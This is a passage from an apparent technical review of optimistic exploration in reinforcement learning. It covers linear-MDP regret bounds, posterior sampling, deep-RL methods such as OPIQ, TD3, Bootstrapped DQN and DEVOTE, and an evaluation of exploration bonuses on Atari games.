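All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a problem such as an Atari game. Bandit learners avoid the equivalent difficulty by generalising. LinUCB assumes that payoffs are a weighted sum of d features, and the regret of linear bandit algorithms of this kind depends on d, not on the number of possible visitors. The obvious counterpart for MDPs is to assume that Q*(s,a) is a weighted sum of d features.

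This assumption isn't sufficient. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020), Weisz and colleagues proved that even a planner with a simulator may need a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H. Their proof uses a family of MDPs that differ in which of exponentially many actions is the special one, and the planner must in effect search for it. Wang, Wang and Kakade showed in 2021 that a learner without a simulator may need exponentially many samples even if the best action in every state is better than the others by a fixed margin. With a simulator, that margin makes the problem tractable. The need to explore, which adds little to the number of samples required in the tabular case, can therefore increase it exponentially here.

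These results apply to every algorithm, including posterior sampling, so they don't count against optimism in particular. But they show that the bandit recipe fails for a reason related to Premise 2. A bandit learner gets noisy samples of the linear function it is trying to fit, whereas an MDP learner never gets samples of Q* and instead fits targets that contain its own current estimates. The average of those targets may not be linear even if Q* is.

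Fitting a line to optimistic targets can push some estimates below their true values. Suppose a learner has three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and fits a straight line to their values. Each action gives no reward and leads to its own next state, worth 1. Q* is therefore a flat line at 1, which the learner can represent exactly. But the learner has hardly explored the state after action 2 and values it at 4, so its targets are 1, 1 and 4. The least-squares fit gives 0.5, 2 and 3.5, which puts the estimate for action 0 below its true value of 1.

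More visits to the three actions don't help, because the targets stay the same while LinUCB's bonus shrinks towards zero. Step 4 of the induction fails because the fitted value is now lower than the average target. In this example the learner would soon explore the overrated state and correct the mistake, but a proof can't rely on that in general.

### Keeping every target within reach

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) restores the guarantee with a stronger assumption, the linear MDP. Both the rewards and the transition probabilities must be linear in the features:

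r(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s′)

Here φ(s,a) is the list of features, and θ and μ(s′) are unknown lists of weights. For any function V of the next state, the average target is then

r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) = φ(s,a)ᵀ[ θ + Σ μ(s′)V(s′) ]

with both sums over s′. This is linear in the features whatever V is. The learner's estimates can be wrong, optimistic or changing, and the targets will still average to something that the learner can fit.

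If transitions were linear in the three-action example, action 1 would lead half the time to the state after action 0 and half the time to the state after action 2. The average targets would then be 1, 2.5 and 4, which lie on a straight line, so no estimate would fall below the true value.

The general condition, called Bellman completeness, requires that for every Q the learner can represent, it can also represent B[Q], the result of applying the Bellman operator to Q. A bandit learner only has to represent one fixed function, but in an MDP the target function changes with the learner's estimates, and the learner must be able to represent every target that results. A table satisfies this condition because it can hold any value for any state and action, so tabular proofs don't need to state it as an assumption.

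The 2019 algorithm, LSVI-UCB, combines the backward induction with LinUCB. At each step, starting from the last, it recomputes the targets for all past transitions and fits weights w to them by ridge regression. It then sets

Q̄ₕ(s,a) = min( φᵀw + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H )

where Λ plays the role of LinUCB's matrix A and β scales the bonus. Because of the bonus and the cap, Q̄ₕ isn't linear, so the algorithm needs more than the completeness of linear functions. The linear MDP is strong enough because it covers every V.

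LSVI-UCB's regret grows as √(d³H⁴K), with no dependence on the number of states. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) improved this to d√(H³K), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that still runs efficiently. For ten features and ten steps, the new bound is smaller by a factor of ten. The paper leaves general nonlinear functions, and models that fit only approximately, to future work.

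A linear MDP is a demanding assumption, especially for the deterministic environments that Moerland and colleagues consider. If actions in such an environment lead to m different states, the transition probabilities can be linear only with at least m features, which saves little compared with a table. However, Wen and Van Roy proved in 2013 that if rewards and transitions are both deterministic and Q* is linear in d features, an optimistic learner can act optimally in all but at most d episodes. Each observed transition then gives an exact equation for Q*, and every episode that earns less than the learner predicted rules out some of the functions it had considered possible. So even with generalisation, optimism transfers in theory to the setting of Moerland and colleagues' 2017 paper, provided that the features can represent Q* exactly.

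### Optimism against posterior sampling

Osband and Van Roy made a different case against optimism, arguing that a learner that sets separate confidence bounds for each state and action, as UCRL2 does, treats too many MDPs as plausible and so explores too much. A tighter set of MDPs would fix this, but finding the best MDP in that set could be computationally intractable. Posterior sampling avoids this trade-off because it doesn't need such a set.

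*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), by Russo and Van Roy, shows how to turn an analysis of an optimistic algorithm into a bound on the average regret of posterior sampling. Given the data, the sampled choice and the truly optimal one have the same distribution, so any upper bound computed from the data has the same average for both. An optimistic algorithm has to calculate its upper bound at every step, but with posterior sampling the bound appears only in the proof, so it can be as tight as mathematics allows even if no computer could evaluate it.

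UCBVI was partly a reply to this criticism, and Osband is one of its three authors. UCRL2 bounds the total error in the estimated transition probabilities, which grows as √(S/n), and multiplies it by the largest possible value. UCBVI instead bounds the error in the average next value, which makes the bonus about ten times smaller when there are 100 possible next states. The variance bonus then removes the excess factor of √H from the worst-case regret. Each episode requires about as much computation as solving a known MDP, so an optimistic algorithm can be both statistically efficient and computationally tractable in tabular problems.

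Optimism and posterior sampling now have the same worst-case rate in tabular MDPs, as Goo and Hong's bound for posterior sampling shows. However, their bound holds on average over the learner's prior, whereas the bound for UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm, holds with high probability in every MDP. Among model-free methods, a randomised Q-learning algorithm from 2023, which draws random step sizes instead of adding bonuses, has the same rate as the version of Jin and colleagues' algorithm that uses the simpler bonus.

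A worst-case rate doesn't determine which method is better on an ordinary problem. UCBVI still adds its bonuses one step at a time, so in O'Donoghue and colleagues' route example it could take the long route many more times than it needs to. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) continues to describe optimistic methods as less efficient because of how they construct their confidence sets. But Luis and colleagues' experiments showed that an optimistic learner with accurate variances can beat posterior sampling.

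Osband and Van Roy's objection has more force when the learner must generalise. In 2020, Zanette and colleagues gave an optimistic algorithm that requires only Bellman completeness for linear functions. It searches for the best combination of weights across all steps at once, and they left open whether this could be done efficiently. In 2024, Golowich and Moitra found the first polynomial-time algorithm for that setting when the number of actions is constant. LSVI-UCB avoids the joint search by adding a separate bonus at each step, but its proof relies on the stronger linear MDP assumption.

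## What neural networks do to optimism

The optimistic algorithms with guarantees store values in a table or compute them from a fixed list of features. A deep network learns its own features, and every training step can change its estimates for states and actions the learner has never tried. An optimistic learner needs those estimates to stay high until it has tried those states and actions.

### Initial optimism that training erases

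In a table, an action's estimate that starts at the highest possible return stays there until the learner tries the action. Networks usually start at the opposite extreme, as Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*. Standard random weights give initial estimates near zero, which is the lowest possible return if rewards are never negative.

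One example has one state and two actions, which give rewards of 0.1 and 1. A greedy learner that starts with both estimates at 0 picks one action at random. That action's estimate rises, so the learner picks it forever, and half the time it is the action with the lower reward. Adding an exploration bonus to the reward makes this worse, because only the action the learner has already taken receives it.

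Raising the constant in a network's last layer makes its outputs start high, but they don't stay high. Suppose a network computes each action's value as a shared number plus a number specific to that action. The shared number starts at 10 and the others at 0. If the learner trains on one action that returns 0, gradient descent changes both numbers equally and ends at 5 and −5. The estimates for all the untried actions drop from 10 to 5. After training on nine actions that return 0, the estimate for an untried tenth action would be 1. Real networks share much more than one number between actions, so the effect is harder to predict. Rashid and colleagues trained ten networks with a starting constant of 3 on the same few data points, and the networks' predictions away from those points differed widely.

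None of the five premises covers this obstacle. The targets in these examples are fixed, so the obstacle would also affect a network in a bandit problem.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to keep the optimism outside the network. Their method, OPIQ (Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-Learning), counts how often the learner has taken each action in each state, N(s,a), and uses

Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C / (N(s,a) + 1)^M

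both to choose actions and to compute targets. With C = 10 and M = 2, the added term is 10 for an untried action, 2.5 after one try and 0.1 after nine. A smaller M makes it fade more slowly, which suits a network because one training step can't overwrite an old estimate. In a table, OPIQ with M of at least 1 has the same regret bound as the simpler version of Jin and colleagues' Q-learning.

On a chain of 100 states, OPIQ clearly beat DQN programs that only added a count-based bonus to the reward. Raising the constant in the last layer helped there but had very little effect in a maze that the learner saw as an image. Only OPIQ and reduced versions of it found the goal in the maze. One of these versions matched a failed program except that it added the count term when choosing actions, so that addition explains its success. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in 50 million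 frames, a quarter of the usual training time.

The method depends on a sensible way of counting situations. Two frames of a video game are rarely identical, so Rashid and colleagues counted low-resolution versions of them in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resolution must be low enough for similar frames to match but high enough to distinguish new situations from familiar ones.

### Overestimation and pessimistic critics

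A deep learner's values also tend to be too high because Q-learning sets its target using the highest of several noisy estimates, an error that has little to do with what the learner has yet to explore. Suppose two actions in the next state are both worth 0, and the learner's estimate of each is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so the target is too high by 0.5 on average. With ten such actions, it would be too high by almost 1.

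Bootstrapping then adds these errors together. If the learner passes through ten states like this in a row, with new errors at each and no discounting, its estimate of the first state's value will be 5 too high on average.

This bias resembles optimism, but it comes from whatever errors the network makes, whereas an optimistic bonus is largest for the actions the learner knows least about and shrinks as it tries them. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) warn in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that the bias can give high values to arbitrarily bad states.

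"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" studied methods that suit tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the forces on a robot's joints. The learner can't compare every possible action, so one network, the actor, learns to choose actions, and another, the critic, estimates their values. On two simulated walking tasks, the critic's estimates were clearly higher than the returns the policy actually earned. The actor can make this worse because it moves towards actions that the critic overrates.

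Their algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

r + γ min( Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′) )

In the example with two actions, suppose the learner picks the action that the first critic rates higher and then uses the lower of the two critics' estimates of its value. If the critics' errors are independent, the average error changes from +0.5 to −0.25. In practice the critics learn from the same data, so their errors are partly the same and the correction is weaker.

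Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation "far preferable" to overestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions, so their values don't spread to other states. In a bandit, underestimation is the more dangerous error, because a learner may never return to an arm it underrates. Deep reinforcement learning therefore gives a reason for pessimism that doesn't apply to bandits, since value estimates also serve as targets for other estimates. Premise 2 identifies the uncertain value inside the target, and Premises 3 and 4 concern a learner becoming too sure of its estimates, but none of the premises implies that the estimates will be too high.

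With two critics, the lower estimate equals their average minus their standard deviation, which is half the gap between them. If they estimate 6 and 10, the average is 8, the standard deviation is 2, and the lower estimate is 6. TD3's target is thus like an optimistic index with the bonus subtracted instead of added. Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses the same kind of target and also rewards the actor for keeping its actions random.

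In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) describe how this pessimism can block exploration. If the lower estimate has a false peak at some action, the actor concentrates its choices around that peak and rarely tries the more distant actions that would reveal the error. They call this "pessimistic underexploration". They also object that these actors explore equally on both sides of their current action, although earlier versions of the policy have usually covered one side already.

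Optimistic Actor-Critic trains the actor and critics on the lower estimate, as before, but when it acts, it shifts its choice towards actions with a high upper estimate, which is the average of the critics' estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation. A limit on this shift keeps the exploring policy close to the trained one. The optimism affects which experiences the learner collects but never directly enters a training target.

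On a simulated humanoid robot, this method scored 5,033 ± 147 and SAC scored 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). It did somewhat better than SAC on two other tasks and about the same on a third, but results on the fifth task varied too much to rank the two methods. To test whether the uncertainty estimate mattered, Ciosek and colleagues shifted the actions towards a high value of the lower estimate instead of the upper one. This reduced performance on the humanoid but made little or no difference on the other tasks.

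The uncertainty estimate has the weakness that Premise 4 describes. Both critics learn from the same target, so with enough data their estimates converge on it, however poor it is. In the example of the newcomer with fifty bus rides and a guess of 7 for dinner, both critics would converge on 7, and the upper estimate would also be 7.

### Choosing how optimistic to be

The right amount of pessimism also seems to depend on the task. In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained two versions of one actor-critic program, one using the average of two critics in its targets and the other using a low estimate. The version with the average did better at making a simulated cheetah run, and the more pessimistic version did better with a one-legged hopper.

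Their method, TOP, uses a bandit algorithm to choose between the two at the start of each episode. The bandit's reward is the improvement in return over the previous episode. These rewards change as the program learns, so TOP uses an exponential-weights algorithm, which doesn't need fixed rewards. TOP matched the better version on both tasks.

It also learns quantiles of the return, so the table includes a version of TD3 that learns them without switching. Scores are averages over ten runs of a million steps.

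| Task | TD3 | TD3 with quantiles | Optimistic Actor-Critic | SAC | TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,349 | 5,315 | 5,899 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 11,723 | 10,815 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 2,896 | 2,237 | 3,688 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,560 | 4,786 | 4,984 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 4,761 | 3,421 | 6,336 |

TOP did best on all five tasks. On Ant, two thirds of its advantage over TD3 came from the quantiles. Optimistic Actor-Critic barely beat SAC on the humanoid in these runs. Ciosek and colleagues had found its clearest advantage on that task, but they had trained the networks more often per step there.

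TOP's optimistic setting uses the plain average of its value estimates, with no bonus for uncertainty. Moskovitz and colleagues call this optimistic because the average tends to be too high. Their results therefore show that less pessimism can help, but not that adding a bonus for uncertainty does.

Researchers have also tried other ways to soften the pessimism. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses the underestimation caused by taking the minimum of two critics. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes training the actor on a more optimistic estimate at first and gradually removing the extra optimism, so that it doesn't bias the final policy.

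### Ensembles and deep exploration

The two critics in TD3 share a target, so their disagreement doesn't measure uncertainty in the target. Bootstrapped DQN avoids this problem by giving each of its output heads a separate target. At the start of each episode, it picks one head at random and uses that head's values to choose actions until the episode ends.

In the two-decision problem, each head would compute the value of going to s′ from its own guess about the untried action c. A learner that follows a head with a high guess goes to s′ and tries c, as it would after a high draw in posterior sampling. If the heads used tables, further trips that end in b wouldn't change their guesses about c. The ensemble therefore needs no separate equation to pass uncertainty back as Premise 3 requires.

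Following one head for a whole episode allows what Osband and colleagues call deep exploration, in which a learner takes several steps to learn something that only the last one reveals. They describe a row of seven states where the learner starts in the middle and has three steps. It knows the left end has a small reward, but not what is at the right end. The first step to the right brings neither reward nor information, and is useful only if two more follow.

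The experiments used chains of up to about 100 states, with three runs per length. For a chain of N states, a learner without deep exploration needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average to meet the criterion for success. This is 611 episodes for a chain of 20 states and more than 500 billion for a chain of 50. Bootstrapped DQN was the only program whose learning time grew slowly with length. A version that switched heads at every step and a version that combined the heads' choices both failed on long chains, so having several value estimates is not enough unless the learner commits to one of them.

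On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% sooner than DQN, though its best scores were similar. Osband and colleagues suggest that random exploration does well in many of these games because small rewards lead the agent toward larger ones.

Keeping the heads different is harder. Despite the method's name, the Atari version trains every head on the same data, because resampling made little difference to the results. Resampling can't help before the first reward, because every resample contains only zero rewards. The heads differ because they start with different random weights, and training each one on its own targets can enlarge the differences. Osband and colleagues were surprised that this was enough, and warned that it "will not work in all situations".

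Osband and colleagues later added a fixed random function, or prior, to each network in the ensemble, so that the networks' predictions would still differ away from the data even if every reward so far had been 0. They left open which priors suit deep reinforcement learning. When Rashid and colleagues tested this method, it did poorly in their maze. It did much better in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but still well below OPIQ.

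DeepSea, the grid in which the learner must move right at every step, has become a standard test of deep exploration. In a 50 × 50 grid, a learner that moves at random needs around 10¹⁵ episodes to reach the far corner. Yet only 1,275 of the cells are reachable, so a learner that tried a new action somewhere in each episode would have tried every action in every reachable cell within 2,550 episodes. The difficulty is having to repeat a long, unrewarding route to reach the next unexplored cell along the diagonal, rather than visiting new cells once.

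### Backward updates and an explicit bonus

*Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines an ensemble like this with an explicit bonus in a method called OB2I. The method adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the heads' estimates to the rewards and next-state values in the targets. It then updates each stored episode from the last step to the first, in the same order as UCBVI, so a bonus at the end of the episode can reach the first step in one pass instead of the many that one-step updates in random order may take.

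In a linear MDP, the standard deviation of suitable ensemble estimates provably equals LSVI-UCB's bonus before scaling, but the proof doesn't cover deep networks. In one set of Atari experiments, the bonus had to be multiplied by 0.00005 because bonuses add up over episodes of thousands of steps.

After 20 million frames, OB2I's median score across 49 games, with five runs on each, was 50% of human level. A program that used the same backward updates but applied the bonus only when choosing actions had a median of 38%, and OB2I beat it on 34 games. This suggests that putting the bonus in the targets helps, although the ensemble in both programs already passes some uncertainty back. Both medians are well below the 93% that ordinary DQN reached after 200 million frames, so the results are about early learning.

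An ablation, in which the experimenters remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, gave the following scores.

| Bonus | Updates | *Qbert* | *Space Invaders* | *Freeway* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Backward | 4,275 | 905 | 32.1 |
| Yes | Ordinary | 3,285 | 732 | 20.5 |
| No | Backward | 3,588 | 814 | 21.5 |
| No | Ordinary | 2,207 | 650 | 18.3 |

Backward updates pass back the bonus, but they also spread ordinary rewards faster, which probably explains much of their benefit. If they helped mainly by passing back the bonus, the bonus should raise scores much more with them than without them. It does in *Freeway*, where it adds 10.6 points with backward updates and 2.2 without. In *Space Invaders* the two gains are similar, and in *Qbert* the bonus adds more without backward updates. Bai and colleagues chose the size of the bonus using five games that included these three, so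 the results may somewhat overstate the gains.

They also plot the average bonus during training, which is low at first, rises quickly as the learner starts to explore, and then falls. An accurate measure of parametric uncertainty would be highest at the start, when the learner knows nothing, so the low start is a further sign that random starting weights are a poor stand-in for real uncertainty.

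### DEVOTE and uncertainty between the data

In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues introduced DEVOTE (Deep Epistemic Value functions for Optimistic Exploration), the most detailed attempt to separate these problems. It keeps the idea of random priors but separately treats failures in estimating uncertainty, passing it back to earlier states, and training a policy to follow it.

The estimation failure already appears in ordinary regression. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained ensembles on three clusters of points along a line. An ensemble without priors and one that used small random networks as priors both became confident in the gaps between the clusters, where their predictions were poor. Small random networks are almost straight lines over the range of the data, so if training cancels one at 0 and at 10, it will probably cancel it at 5 too.

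Their replacement is a sum of random cosine waves, with a length scale ℓ that sets how quickly the function varies. The prior's values at two points a distance d apart have a correlation of about

e^(−d²/2ℓ²)

This is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ, so cancelling the prior at one point gives the network almost no information about the prior's value three length scales away.

A test on eight standard regression data sets measured how well each method's uncertainty picked out unfamiliar inputs that were badly predicted, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With ℓ = 0.25, the cosine priors averaged 0.844, compared with 0.749 for the network priors and 0.734 for an ensemble trained with the statistical bootstrap. However, the bootstrap ensemble's uncertainty correlated more strongly with the size of the errors, at 0.304 compared with 0.176. The cosine priors are therefore better at marking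 unfamiliar inputs, which is mostly what exploration needs, than at predicting how wrong the network is.

Like the loss of initial optimism, this failure can happen even when the target is fixed, so it doesn't follow from the premises. Premise 1 even suggests the opposite, because it says ordinary supervised learning is the easy case.

### How the prior leaks into the targets

With ordinary one-step targets, a prior g adds γg(s′,a′) − g(s,a) to the reward that the trainable part of the network has to fit. In a table, this would do no lasting harm because the added terms cancel along a path and the trainable part settles at the true value minus g. A network, however, has to learn this irregular function from its own changing estimates, and errors spread as it learns.

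The size of the added term depends on the length scale ℓ. Suppose g has a standard deviation of 1, γ is 1, and consecutive inputs are a distance of 1 apart. The added term then has a standard deviation of about 0.89 if ℓ is 1 and 0.13 if ℓ is 7.5. Priors with short length scales, which best preserve uncertainty between data points, therefore also add the most noise to the targets.

DEVOTE prevents this with a separate loss for each of its three networks: b, which estimates values, c, which cancels the prior, and u, which passes uncertainty back. Each loss is the average of a squared error:

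- for b: [ r + γb(s′,a′) − b(s,a) ]²
- for c: [ g(s,a) + c(s,a) ]²
- for u: [ γ( |g(s′,a′) + c(s′,a′)| + u(s′,a′) ) − u(s,a) ]²

The prior doesn't appear in the first loss, so it can't affect the values. A single loss constrains only the sum of the parts, so their errors can cancel. If b were 2 too high and another part 2 too low, the joint error would be 0 and training would stop, while separate losses would total 4 + 4 = 8. Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove that for fixed targets and flexible enough networks, separate losses have a solution that also minimises the joint loss. The proof covers the version without absolute values.

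DEVOTE also has two actors. The first maximises b and only supplies the next action a′ in the target for b, so that exploration doesn't distort the values. The second maximises the sum of b (rescaled to a standard range), u and |g + c|, and it chooses every action the learner takes. It also supplies a′ in the target for u, so the uncertainty passed back is what the learner will meet if it keeps exploring. This is close to Premise 3, with the exploring policy as the future policy.

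In an evaluation of a fixed policy for the simulated cheetah, separate losses gave better uncertainty estimates than a joint loss at length scales of 2.5 or more, but not at every shorter one. The joint loss also led to severe overestimates of value at short length scales.

We could predict from premises 2 to 4 that uncertainty would need to be passed back, but we could not predict the leak, which is a side effect of one way of doing so.

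DEVOTE's value network predicts a distribution over a set of value ranges, and its targets do not use the lower of two critics. Diaz-Bone and colleagues cite earlier work in which such pessimistic targets reduced performance when combined with other modern techniques, and they found that predicting a distribution was less prone to overestimation. If this finding holds more widely, pessimism may be only one way to control overestimation, and its conflict with optimism would be less fundamental than TD3 and SAC suggest.

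### Losing the ability to adapt

Once a learner has explored a region, c cancels the prior there and the bonus disappears. The exploring actor must then find a way to another region, so its goal keeps changing. Networks that train for a long time on changing goals can become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One symptom is a growing share of dormant neurons, whose average activity is below 5% of the average for their layer.

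Diaz-Bone and colleagues showed this in a U-shaped maze with no reward. Without a countermeasure, the share of dormant neurons grew and the learner eventually stopped reaching new places. In one pair of runs, both learners had explored the area around the start by 250,000 steps. By 500,000 steps, only the learner with the countermeasure had entered the other corridor.

The countermeasure is a soft reset, which at regular intervals moves the weights part of the way towards new random values:

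θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

In the main experiments, λ is 0.5 and a reset happens every 250,000 steps. Resets apply only to u and the exploring actor, so the learner keeps what it has learned about rewards. Stronger resets led to better coverage of the maze. Dormant neurons don't fully explain the lack of exploration, because a moderate reset reduced them almost to zero and the learner still explored too little.

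Premise 2 covered moving targets, but only as a problem for estimation. A table can track a moving target if the step size is suitable, because its entries can then change as easily after a million updates as after ten. A neural network can gradually lose its ability to change as it is trained.

### DEVOTE's test results

Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran five environments with five random seeds each. In three of them there was no reward, and the score was the share of the environment that the learner visited:

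- DeepSea on a 50 × 50 grid, for 500,000 steps
- a spiral maze in which the learner starts at the centre, for 5 million steps
- the simulated cheetah, scored on the range of velocities it reached, for 5 million steps

In the other two tasks, which ran for 40 million steps, an agent that follows an easy reward learns a useful skill but then gets stuck. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns rewards for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocks the direct path. In PickAndPlace, a robot arm earns rewards for lifting a cube, but these rewards don't indicate where to put the cube.

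The experiments compared DEVOTE with SAC alone and with three methods built on the same version of SAC: the novelty bonus from RND, Thompson sampling over an ensemble with random priors, and SOMBRL, which seeks out situations where its learned model of the environment is uncertain. SOMBRL was adapted to fit this setup, so its results may differ from the original's.

DEVOTE matched the best of the others on DeepSea and beat them all in the other four environments. The others were less consistent. RND did well on DeepSea and the cheetah but failed in the spiral maze, where Thompson sampling did well. RND was the only one of the four to reach the goal in AntMaze, but in PickAndPlace it explored fewer cube positions than plain SAC. SOMBRL explored more than SAC in all three environments without rewards.

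DEVOTE may have benefited from having its length scale tuned for each environment. The scale was chosen from four values after a preliminary test of exploration, and was set to 1 in three environments and 7.5 in the other two. The wrong value considerably reduced coverage in the spiral maze and with the cheetah. A new task would require a similar search. The paper acknowledges that its priors rely on simple assumptions about smoothness, which may not suit higher-dimensional problems or learned features. Its experiments tested only learners that observe the state directly, mostly in continuous control, and the paper leaves images to future work.

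They also removed one component at a time in the environments without rewards. Separate losses improved coverage in all three. In DeepSea, each cell has its own input to the network, so almost any random prior worked and the cosine waves mattered less. With the cheetah, the type of prior and the method of passing uncertainty back mattered most. In the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving, removing the soft resets reduced coverage the most. The difficulty that Moerland and colleagues identified is therefore real in deep networks, but a learner that solved only that difficulty would still have stopped exploring the maze too soon.

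## How sparsely optimism is used and what explains it

Premise 5 is partly a claim about practice, which we can check by looking at how widely used algorithms explore by default.

### Default exploration rules

DQN explores with ε-greedy. Its successor Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN and originally explored with noisy networks, which add random noise to the network's weights instead of choosing random actions. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) also ran a version of Rainbow with ε-greedy, in which ε falls from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. In a run of 200 million frames, the program takes a random action 1% of the time for the remaining 99.5% of training.

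Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns a policy that gives each action a probability, and explores by sampling from it. As Imagawa and colleagues describe, PPO's objective includes the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. This stops the policy from settling on one action too early. SAC does much the same. According to *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), so does Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment from images and trains a policy inside that model.

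Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training language models to reason. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) gives the GRPO objective, which rewards correct answers and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, but includes no exploration bonus.

| Algorithm | Typical use | Default exploration |
|---|---|---|
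| DQN | Atari games | Random action with probability ε |
| PPO | Games and robot control | Sampling from the policy, with a reward for entropy |
| SAC | Continuous control | Sampling from the policy, with a reward for entropy |
| Dreamer | Games and control from images | Sampling from the policy, with a reward for entropy |
| GRPO | Language models | Sampling several answers from the current model |

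Rewarding entropy is different from rewarding uncertainty. Suppose a policy maximises its average estimated value plus 0.5 times its entropy, and two actions have estimated values of 1 and 0. The policy will choose the worse action about 12% of the time, whether the learner has tried that action once or a million times.

None of these five algorithms uses optimism by default. In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues still described practical deep reinforcement learning as relying largely on random changes to actions, drawn independently at each step. The main exception is tree search, where programs such as AlphaGo Zero use an optimistic rule as standard.

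### What existed in 2017

Researchers had already tried several forms of optimism when Moerland and colleagues wrote their paper. Its appendix lists Bayesian Q-learning, a 2014 method that draws random value functions from a linear model, and Bootstrapped DQN. It also lists a second group of methods, which reward the learner for reaching states it has rarely visited. One of these, from *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), gives a bonus when the learner's model predicts the next state badly. On 14 Atari games, DQN learned significantly faster with this bonus than with ε-greedy alone.

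Moerland and colleagues separate these novelty bonuses from optimism about values. A learner with a novelty bonus might keep walking around a room to see it from every angle, long after it had learned the value of everything there. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws the line less sharply. It puts optimism, visit counts and prediction errors in one family of bonuses, and notes that optimistic and count-based methods are often hard to tell apart.

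Whether optimism was "sparsely applied" depends partly on whether novelty bonuses count as optimism. Moerland and colleagues acknowledge that methods using these bonuses had the best results on hard exploration problems such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. If the bonuses count, optimism was already the leading approach to hard exploration in 2017 and was rare only in standard algorithms.

Novelty bonuses also avoid much of the problem in Premise 4. A bonus added to the reward enters the one-step target, so ordinary bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states. If the newcomer in the city example got a bonus for each new restaurant at the harbour, the estimated value of the bus ride would rise after the first few dinners. The method is crude because it gives bonuses only for actions the learner has taken, and per-step bonuses can add up to too much over a long path. But if failing to pass uncertainty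 back were the main obstacle, these bonuses should have outperformed random exploration fairly generally.

### Bonuses on 60 Atari games

Taïga and colleagues tested whether they did, in a study first published in 2020. Earlier papers had combined their bonuses with different learning algorithms and training times, so it was hard to tell what had caused an improvement. Taïga and colleagues added each bonus to the same Rainbow program and trained it on 60 games for 200 million frames, with five runs per game. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, so the program couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

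They compared four bonuses. Two used pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the program has seen similar frames, based on a model of the game's images. The other two, RND and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), used prediction errors. ICM tries to predict the consequences of the program's actions. All four programs also used ε-greedy, so comparing them with a fifth that used only ε-greedy measures what each bonus adds. A sixth program used noisy networks, as the original Rainbow did.

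Taïga and colleagues tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as is usual, and the bonuses worked very well there. The table shows final scores on the seven games that an earlier classification labelled as hard to explore with sparse rewards.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,435 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
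| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 4,340 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,646 |
| *Solaris* | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 3,025 |
| *Freeway* | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| *Pitfall!* | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −15.7 |

Outside *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonuses made little difference or did harm. Across all 60 games, RND's final average score was higher than ε-greedy's on 25, lower on 34 and the same on one. In *Chopper Command*, an easy game to explore, RND scored 2,675 and ε-greedy scored 12,578. Noisy networks beat ε-greedy on 44 games, although they explore randomly and were not tuned for this study.

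Tuning on a single unusual game might have made the bonuses too large for the others. Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned RND and one of the pseudo-count methods on five games that were more typical, but this didn't change the overall result. Training for a billion frames didn't change it either. On the hard games, only RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* benefited from the extra training.

They suggest that Rainbow already does part of what a bonus is for. It stores past transitions and trains more often on those it predicted badly, so it can learn a lot from a rare success without repeating it. The games in the table were labelled "hard" because DQN with ε-greedy had failed on them, and a stronger learner with the same exploration rule did much better on several. This also casts some doubt on the gains that other exploration methods, such as the uncertainty Bellman equation, showed over plain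 DQN.

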